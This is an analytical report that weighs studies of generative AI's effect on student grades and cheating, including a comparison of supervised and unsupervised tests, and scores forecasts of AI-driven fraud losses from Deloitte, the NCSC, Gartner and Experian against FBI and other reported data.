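Three studies use difference-in-differences to compare courses before and after ChatGPT, with courses where AI is little help as the comparison group. This design avoids comparing strong students with weak ones. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) uses grades from an Israeli university, and Chirikov uses grades from Texas. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang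 and colleagues, 2026) covers a public university in the American Midwest.

| Study | What made a course exposed to AI | Estimated effect on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues | At least 40% of the grade from take-home work or presentations | 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 |
| Chirikov | A larger share of writing and coding tasks | 0.12 points out of 4 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | A larger share of the grade from unsupervised work | 0.01 to 0.07 points out of 4 |

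The last two estimates compare a fully exposed course with an unexposed one. On the same basis, Chirikov found that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points. The average course in his sample had an exposure of 0.24, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The actual share of As rose from 44 to 48 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

Chirikov's best evidence that AI did the students' work is that the extra As appeared mostly in courses with more homework. The effect of exposure to AI on the share of As was 16 points larger in those courses than in courses with little homework, where it was close to zero. If AI had taught students more, their grades should also have risen in courses marked mainly by exams. He repeated the analysis using oral presentations, where AI helps less, and found no effect.

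Zumel Dumlao and colleagues had trouble separating AI's effect on grades from the pandemic's. During 2020–2022, grades in courses with more unsupervised work fell by 0.06 points relative to other courses. If that gap would have closed by 2023 without AI, then AI raised relative grades in those courses by 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the gap would have persisted, AI raised them by 0.07. The researchers rule out an effect larger than 0.11, which is less than half the step from a B- to a B. Students' pre-university test scores became less predictive of their grades in general, but the researchers found no greater decline in courses with more unsupervised work.

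They criticise the Israeli study because a course could move between the exposed and unexposed groups as its assessments changed, and because the effect is not statistically significant in the strictest models. But their own sample comes from an archive to which teachers mostly upload syllabuses voluntarily, and it leaves out large programmes such as business, nursing and computer science, where AI may matter more.

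Grades can change little even if many students cheat. Grades in the Midwestern university's courses average about 3.5 out of 4, which leaves many students little room to improve. If outsourcing coursework raises a final grade by 0.3 points, from a B to a B+, an average effect of 0.07 would mean that 23 per cent of students in fully exposed courses had started doing it, and an effect of 0.01 would mean 3 per cent. Where teachers fix how many As they award, grades can't rise at all. In the Israeli data, grades rose clearly in courses without standardised grading but not in those with it.

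### Tests with and without supervision

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an American maths platform, to compare the same kinds of questions with and without supervision. They split the problems into word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent practising word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

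Speeding through practice problems may not break a rule. The platform's placement tests, which more than 400 colleges use to decide which maths course a student can take, provide more direct evidence about cheating. Students took some of these tests with a supervisor in the room and others alone.

| Word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
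| Time taken | −11.6% | no change |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |

If students began by getting 60 per cent of the word problems right, these changes in the odds would raise the figure to about 74 per cent when they worked alone and lower it to about 53 per cent under supervision. A better syllabus or a stronger intake should have improved both scores. It is hard to explain without outside help why students would become faster and more accurate only when unsupervised, and only on questions they can paste into a chatbot.

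The decline under supervision is the less certain result. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2 to 44 per cent. FutureEd notes that the researchers also couldn't see whether students had a chatbot open. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and has little to gain from publicising that students cheat on its tests.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports an even larger effect in a Chinese county, based on following 26,811 secondary-school pupils, about 80 per cent of whom used AI by June 2025. After pupils started using it, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the time they spent on each assignment fell by 30 per cent. Within six months, their scores in closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. About 81 per cent of the AI users, or roughly two thirds of all the pupils, finished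 their homework faster than the fastest non-users, scored about as well on it as a chatbot would, and did badly in exams.

The fall in exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil below about 92 per cent of those who don't use AI. An effect this large is reason for caution. Pupils chose when to start using AI, and some may have done so just as they were losing interest in school, which would have lowered their marks anyway. They also reported their own starting dates. Still, it is hard to explain why homework scores rose while exam scores fell unless pupils had AI do their homework, though some of these pupils may previously have copied from classmates.

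### A stronger case than for financial fraud

The evidence that AI increased deception is stronger for coursework than for any of the financial frauds, because teachers can test the same skill with and without supervision. Insurance claims and romance scams can't be repeated under supervision or without AI. Supervised schoolwork therefore provides a comparison group that national fraud totals lack.

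The number of students who cheat may have risen much less than the amount of work they outsource. In Turnitin's figures, the share of papers written mostly by AI rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to about 15 per cent, while the share that were near-complete copies fell by less than one percentage point. If dishonest submissions didn't increase, nearly all of the other 14 points must be work that teachers allowed, or that students would otherwise have bought or got from friends in a form Turnitin couldn't match. That seems unlikely, given that most of the high-school students Lee and colleagues surveyed thought a chatbot shouldn't write a whole paper.

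Universities can reverse some of the increase by supervising more work, without having to detect AI. Princeton cut its scheduled take-home finals from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, according to figures that Topaz and Bahl cite. Other universities have changed more slowly. At the Midwestern university that Zumel Dumlao and colleagues studied, the typical student's courses still based at least half of the grade on unsupervised work after ChatGPT's release, slightly more than before the pandemic. In HEPI's latest survey, 65 per cent of British students said their assessments had changed significantly in response to AI, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students*.

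## Forecasts of a surge compared with the outcomes

The most quoted forecast about fraud came in May 2024 from the consultancy Deloitte, which wrote that generative AI could help push American losses to $40 billion in 2027. Reported losses have so far stayed close to the path that figure implies, but they were growing faster before ChatGPT's release. Losses from business email compromise, which Deloitte singled out as especially vulnerable to AI, have hardly risen. Several other forecasts contain no figure that can be checked.

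### Deloitte's three scenarios

The forecast starts from losses of $12.3 billion in 2023. That is the total for all 26 types of crime that the FBI's complaint centre tracked that year, including ransomware, stalking and threats of violence. The total covers nearly all reported internet crime, whether or not the criminals used AI.

Deloitte's fraud specialists gave each of the 26 types a score for how much generative AI adds to its risk. They then assumed a growth rate for each type up to 2027 under three scenarios for how widely criminals adopt AI: conservative, base and aggressive. The article lists neither the scores nor the growth rates, so outsiders can't check them. It also has no scenario without criminal use of AI, which readers would need to work out how much of the increase AI causes.

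The article doesn't specify which scenario produces $40 billion, although the phrase "as much as" suggests it is the highest. Press reports give the other two totals. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative one at about $22 billion, and Richardson (2024), in *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*, puts the base case at $30 billion. The $40 billion figure is therefore the aggressive scenario, a third higher than Deloitte's base case.

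The stated growth rate of 32 per cent a year doesn't quite fit either. It would turn $12.3 billion into $37 billion by 2027, and reaching $40 billion would take 34 per cent.

Deloitte advises companies on fraud and risk, and its article ends by urging banks to spend more on anti-fraud teams. In September 2024, Deloitte (2024) repeated the $40 billion figure, without the scenarios, on a page about how risk management and internal audit can reduce AI-enabled fraud. A firm in that business has more reason to publicise $40 billion than $22 billion, though this doesn't make the forecast wrong.

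### Why the near match proves little

The table compares the three scenarios with two benchmarks, which extend the 2018 to 2022 trend in losses reported to the FBI without assuming anything about AI. One continues the average growth rate, and the other continues the average increase in dollars. Both start from the same $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2018 to 2022 totals come from the FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report*. The 2025 figures for the scenarios assume steady growth, because the forecast was only for 2027.

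| | Annual growth | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | 16% | $16.4 billion | $22 billion |
| Base scenario | 25% | $19.2 billion | $30 billion |
| Aggressive scenario, at the stated rate | 32% | $21.4 billion | $37 billion |
| Earlier growth rate continues | 40% | $24.0 billion | $47 billion |
| Earlier dollar increase continues | | $16.1 billion | $20 billion |
| Actual | 28% | $20.3 billion | |

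The FBI's headline total for 2025 was $20.9 billion, but losses for the individual types of crime add up to $20.3 billion, which is the closer match to Deloitte's starting figure. The $20.3 billion is about 5 per cent above Deloitte's base scenario and 5 per cent below its aggressive one. The two scenarios assume different levels of AI adoption, and two years of data fit both equally well.

The result also fits a forecast that leaves out AI. Projecting losses forward at their old growth rate gives $24 billion for 2025, more than in the aggressive scenario.

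The straight-line benchmark gives only $16 billion, which would leave $4 billion to attribute to AI, but straight-line projections have been unreliable for this series. Extending the 2018 to 2020 increase would have put 2022 losses at $5.7 billion, and extending the growth rate would have put them at $6.5 billion, but the actual total was $10.3 billion. Losses can evidently far exceed either kind of trend for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

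A more demanding test is to look at each type of crime separately, as the risk scores do. If AI drove the growth, losses should have sped up in the crimes where it helps most. The next table covers the ten named types with the largest losses in 2025.

| Type of crime | Growth in losses, 2020–2022 | Growth in losses, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +884% | +89% |
| Business email compromise | +47% | +3% |
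| Tech support | +451% | +131% |
| Personal data breach | +282% | +77% |
| Romance and confidence | +23% | +42% |
| Government impersonation | +119% | +102% |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | +6% | +63% |
| Data breach | +256% | −19% |
| Employment | −16% | +417% |
| Credit card and cheque | +103% | +63% |

Growth slowed in seven of the ten fraud categories and sped up in three. Two of those three, romance scams and fake jobs, depend on written conversation, so AI may well have contributed. But the three account for only about a tenth of the increase in total losses between 2023 and 2025. Investment fraud accounts for half, and it grew much faster before ChatGPT.

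### The forecast for business email compromise

Deloitte's most specific claim was about email, where it argued that generative AI would let criminals target many businesses at once with the same resources or fewer. It estimated that "generative AI email fraud losses" could reach about $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario, compared with about $2.7 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2022.

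This forecast is a better test than the total because it is well above the earlier trend. Security Boulevard's *FBI 2020 IC3 Report BEC and EAC Losses Continue to Rise* (2021) puts losses from business email compromise at $1.29 billion in 2018. By 2022 they had risen to $2.74 billion, an increase of 21 per cent a year. Reaching the forecast $11.5 billion would require growth of about 34 per cent a year.

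| | Aggressive scenario | Earlier trend continues | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2023 | $3.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2024 | $4.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.4 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2027 | $11.5 billion | $7.0 billion | |

Losses in 2025 were less than half of what the aggressive scenario implied and well below the earlier trend. The number of complaints was almost unchanged from 2022 to 2024, then rose by 16 per cent in 2025. The average loss fell slightly, from about $126,000 in 2022 to $123,000 in 2025.

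The forecast could be read in other ways. If the $11.5 billion covers only emails written with AI, the forecast has missed by more, because those losses can't exceed the $3.0 billion for the whole category. The FBI tagged $30 million of that $3.0 billion as involving AI, although victims can rarely tell. If the $11.5 billion is the total for 2024 to 2027, losses would average $2.9 billion a year, which is no increase and would be strange for an aggressive scenario.

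The missed email forecast belongs to Deloitte's aggressive scenario, so it doesn't refute the base scenario, for which the article gives no email figure. But the $40 billion total also comes from the aggressive scenario, in which business email compromise supplies about 30 per cent of the increase. So far it has supplied about 1 per cent. The total has stayed near the forecast path because investment and tech support scams grew instead. This evidence goes against the mechanism the forecast described, but AI may still have contributed to the total, since criminals also use it in investment scams.

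### How $40 billion became the cost of AI

Deloitte predicted that AI could "enable" fraud losses to reach $40 billion, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios differ by $18 billion. Many later accounts of the forecast attribute the whole $40 billion to AI, although that total includes the 2023 baseline.

The wording began to change almost at once. Quartz described the $40 billion as American banking losses, "a massive sum enabled by widespread scams powered by generative AI". Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024) kept the original wording in its text but not in its headline. Much of the money in the FBI's data was not lost by banks, because victims of investment scams mostly pay in cryptocurrency and bear the loss themselves.

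By September 2024, Richardson was reporting that "fraud from generative AI" would rise from $12.3 billion in 2023. That would mean AI had already caused every loss on the FBI's list in 2023, including ransomware. Even in 2025, the losses the FBI tagged as involving AI came to only $893 million. Biometric Update's *Deepfake financial fraud to surge over the next 12 months, Deloitte reveals* likewise describes $40 billion in losses as "caused by generative AI-powered fraud".

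Later accounts of the forecast left out the country it covered and who made it. Biometric Update's *Generative AI has ushered in a new era of fraud* describes a report by Plaid, a financial technology company that sells a fraud-prevention product. Plaid wrote that losses would reach $40 billion "globally", driven largely by AI. *40 Billion AI Fraud Problem 2027 Projections*, by ScamVerify, which sells scam checks, puts worldwide AI-enabled losses at $12.5 billion in 2025 and credits the $40 billion forecast to two other companies, Juniper Research and Experian.

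The number appears in several places, but every instance seems to come from one scenario based on assumed growth rates, so a reader may mistake repetitions of one estimate for independent ones.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment

On 24 January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. "Almost certainly" is the highest level on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. The NCSC based its judgement on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research. It has no commercial interest in the forecast, but its job includes persuading organisations to take security seriously.

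The assessment predicted that AI would help criminals most with social engineering, which means manipulating people through phishing and similar tricks, and would help little with moving through a network after breaking in. It predicted larger gains for unskilled criminals, who start from a low base, than for skilled ones. It also said that defenders' use of AI would offset some of the harm, but that the size of this effect was not yet known.

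The forecast's two-year period ended in January 2026, but its accuracy can't be judged because it included no measure of volume or impact. Even a 1 per cent increase would satisfy it. The forecast was also about cyber attacks, which overlap only partly with fraud. British fraud incidents did rise during the period, but many involved the misuse of card details.

The assessment also says that increases in attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that rule, any rise would confirm the forecast, whatever its cause. For example, the NCSC thought AI would probably increase ransomware attacks, and American ransomware complaints rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. But there had been 3,729 in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

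In its annual review for 2024, the NCSC said criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but again gave no figure. Its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), predicts more frequent and intense threats by 2027, also without a figure.

### One fake job candidate in four

Gartner (2025), a research company whose clients include employers, predicted in July 2025 that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. In the same announcement, it reported that 6 per cent of 3,000 job candidates surveyed admitted impersonating someone in an interview or having someone impersonate them.

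The prediction almost certainly didn't come from the survey, which took place in the second quarter of 2025. Ascott (2025) had already repeated the prediction in *AI Deepfake Scammers Infiltrating The Hiring Processes At Alarming Rates, Gartner Reports* on 9 April, nine days into that quarter. The survey also measures something different, since a real person with an honest profile can get a friend to take the interview, and an invented person's profile may never lead to an interview. The announcement gives no method for reaching the one-in-four figure.

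Ascott wrote "job candidates" where the later announcement has "candidate profiles", and one person can submit many profiles. If 300 honest people each submit one profile and five fraudsters each submit 20, a quarter of the profiles are fake, although fraudsters make up less than 2 per cent of the applicants. Software that fills in forms could therefore make the prediction about profiles come true without employers hiring many more impostors.

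At the start of 2024, California's community colleges already suspected that about a quarter of their applications were fraudulent, so the predicted quarter isn't absurd for applications that are free to submit. But testing the prediction will require a definition of "fake" and a worldwide sample of profiles, and the announcement provides neither. Companies are already using the figure. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, quotes it in *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification* to introduce a Gartner report that readers can download in exchange for their contact details.

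### The death of the essay

The earliest forecasts were about schoolwork. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, Marche warned in The Atlantic that nobody was prepared for what AI would do to universities (*The College Essay Is Dead*, 2022). His central prediction, quoted in JL's mailing-list exchange *Disagreement about AI and education* (2022), was that the whole tradition of teaching through essays was "about to be disrupted from the ground up". Marche also quoted Kevin Bryan, a University of Toronto professor, who had written that it was no longer possible to set take-home exams or homework.

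Three days later Herman (2022), a teacher in California, made a narrower point in *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English*. In his experience, pupils had always been able to avoid reading by using study guides and videos, but unless they plagiarised, they eventually had to write for themselves. He thought that might be about to change.

These were opinions without deadlines or supporting data, and the writers had no product to sell beyond the articles. Taken literally, the headline was wrong. *Why We Must Fight the Demise of the Essay* (RealClearBooks, August 2025) still described the essay as under attack. It also points out that the essay section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, became optional in 2016 and that its removal was announced in January 2021, so the essay was losing ground before chatbots. Bryan was wrong about what universities could do, since many still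 set unsupervised work.

He was much closer to the truth about whether they should. Gaps between students' supervised and unsupervised results suggest that unsupervised work has become a poor guide to what students know. Herman's prediction has held up best, since students can now avoid the blank page and many of them do.

### The scores

Two more recent forecasts cannot yet be checked against outcomes. Deloitte's *Authorized push payment fraud* estimates that Americans lost $8.3 billion in 2024 to scams in which they made the payment themselves. It forecasts losses of $14.9 billion by 2028 in its baseline scenario (growth of 16 per cent a year) and $18.2 billion in an aggressive one (22 per cent), and expects generative AI and AI agents to fuel the growth. By its own estimates, losses to imposter scams, a large part of this fraud, grew by 27 per cent a year from 2020 to 2024. Total losses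 could therefore reach even the aggressive forecast while growing more slowly than imposter scam losses did in those years.

Experian, a credit-data company that sells fraud prevention, predicted in January 2026 that the year would be a "tipping point" for AI-enabled fraud (Gerut, 2026, *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*). The company expected this to force a debate about who is liable when AI agents shop on people's behalf, but it gave no number for the fraud itself.

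| Forecast | Date | Quantity and deadline | Method | Author's interest | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marche: the college essay is dead | December 2022 | None | Opinion | None beyond the article | Literally wrong; right that AI would undermine unsupervised essays |
| Herman: pupils may no longer have to write | December 2022 | None | Teaching experience | None beyond the article | Largely right |
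| NCSC: more and worse cyber attacks | January 2024 | No quantity; two years | Intelligence assessment | Promotes cyber security | Cannot be scored |
| Deloitte: US fraud losses | May 2024 | $22, $30 or $40 billion in 2027 | Expert scores and assumed growth | Sells risk advice | Open; between the base and aggressive paths, but so far below the earlier growth trend |
| Deloitte: email fraud | May 2024 | $11.5 billion by 2027 (aggressive) | Same | Same | Far off course: $3.0 billion in 2025 against $6.4 billion |
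| Gartner: fake candidate profiles | By April 2025 | One in four by 2028 | Not stated | Sells advice to employers | Open; no definition or baseline |
| Deloitte: push payment fraud | September 2025 or later | $14.9 or $18.2 billion by 2028 | Scenarios using FTC data | Sells risk advice | Open |
| Experian: tipping point | January 2026 | No quantity; 2026 | Not stated | Sells fraud prevention | Cannot be scored |

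### Whether the warnings defeated themselves

Forecasters can reply that a warning succeeds when people act on it and prevent the harm. Some organizations did act. Cisco and Google have brought back in-person interviews to catch impostors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Princeton has cut most of its take-home finals. If cheating there falls, the people who predicted trouble in 2022 will deserve some of the credit.

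The argument is weaker for business email compromise, because the main defences are older than the forecast. In its report for 2022, the FBI already advised companies to confirm payment requests by calling a number they knew to be genuine. That year, a team it had set up in 2018 to freeze stolen money stopped $433 million of the $591 million it pursued in business email cases. Losses fell by 6 per cent in 2024, the year Deloitte published its warning. For the warning to explain much of that fall, banks and their customers would have had to read it, buy new systems and install them within about seven months. The Arup deepfake, which was widely reported that February, may have done more than the warning to make finance staff suspicious.

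If the Gartner prediction fails, in-person interviews won't explain the failure either. Employers meet candidates only after they have submitted their profiles, so interviews can reduce fake hires but don't remove fake profiles.

The reply also makes a forecast impossible to refute unless the forecaster allowed for better defences in advance, because any failure of losses to rise can be credited to the warning. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing one figure for losses if defences stay as they are and another for losses if they improve. Deloitte's 2024 scenarios varied only how widely criminals adopted AI. Its later forecast for push payment fraud comes closer to this approach, because its aggressive scenario is explicitly one in which AI-driven fraud outpaces defences.

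A stronger defence of the forecasts, at least for total losses, is that their deadlines have not passed. AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024, and their effect on losses could arrive late. If total losses keep growing at their 2023 to 2025 rate, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027, between the base and aggressive scenarios. Reaching $40 billion would take growth of 40 per cent a year, and losses have grown that fast before. Losses from business email compromise, however, would have to nearly double in 2026 and again in 2027 to reach the level forecast.
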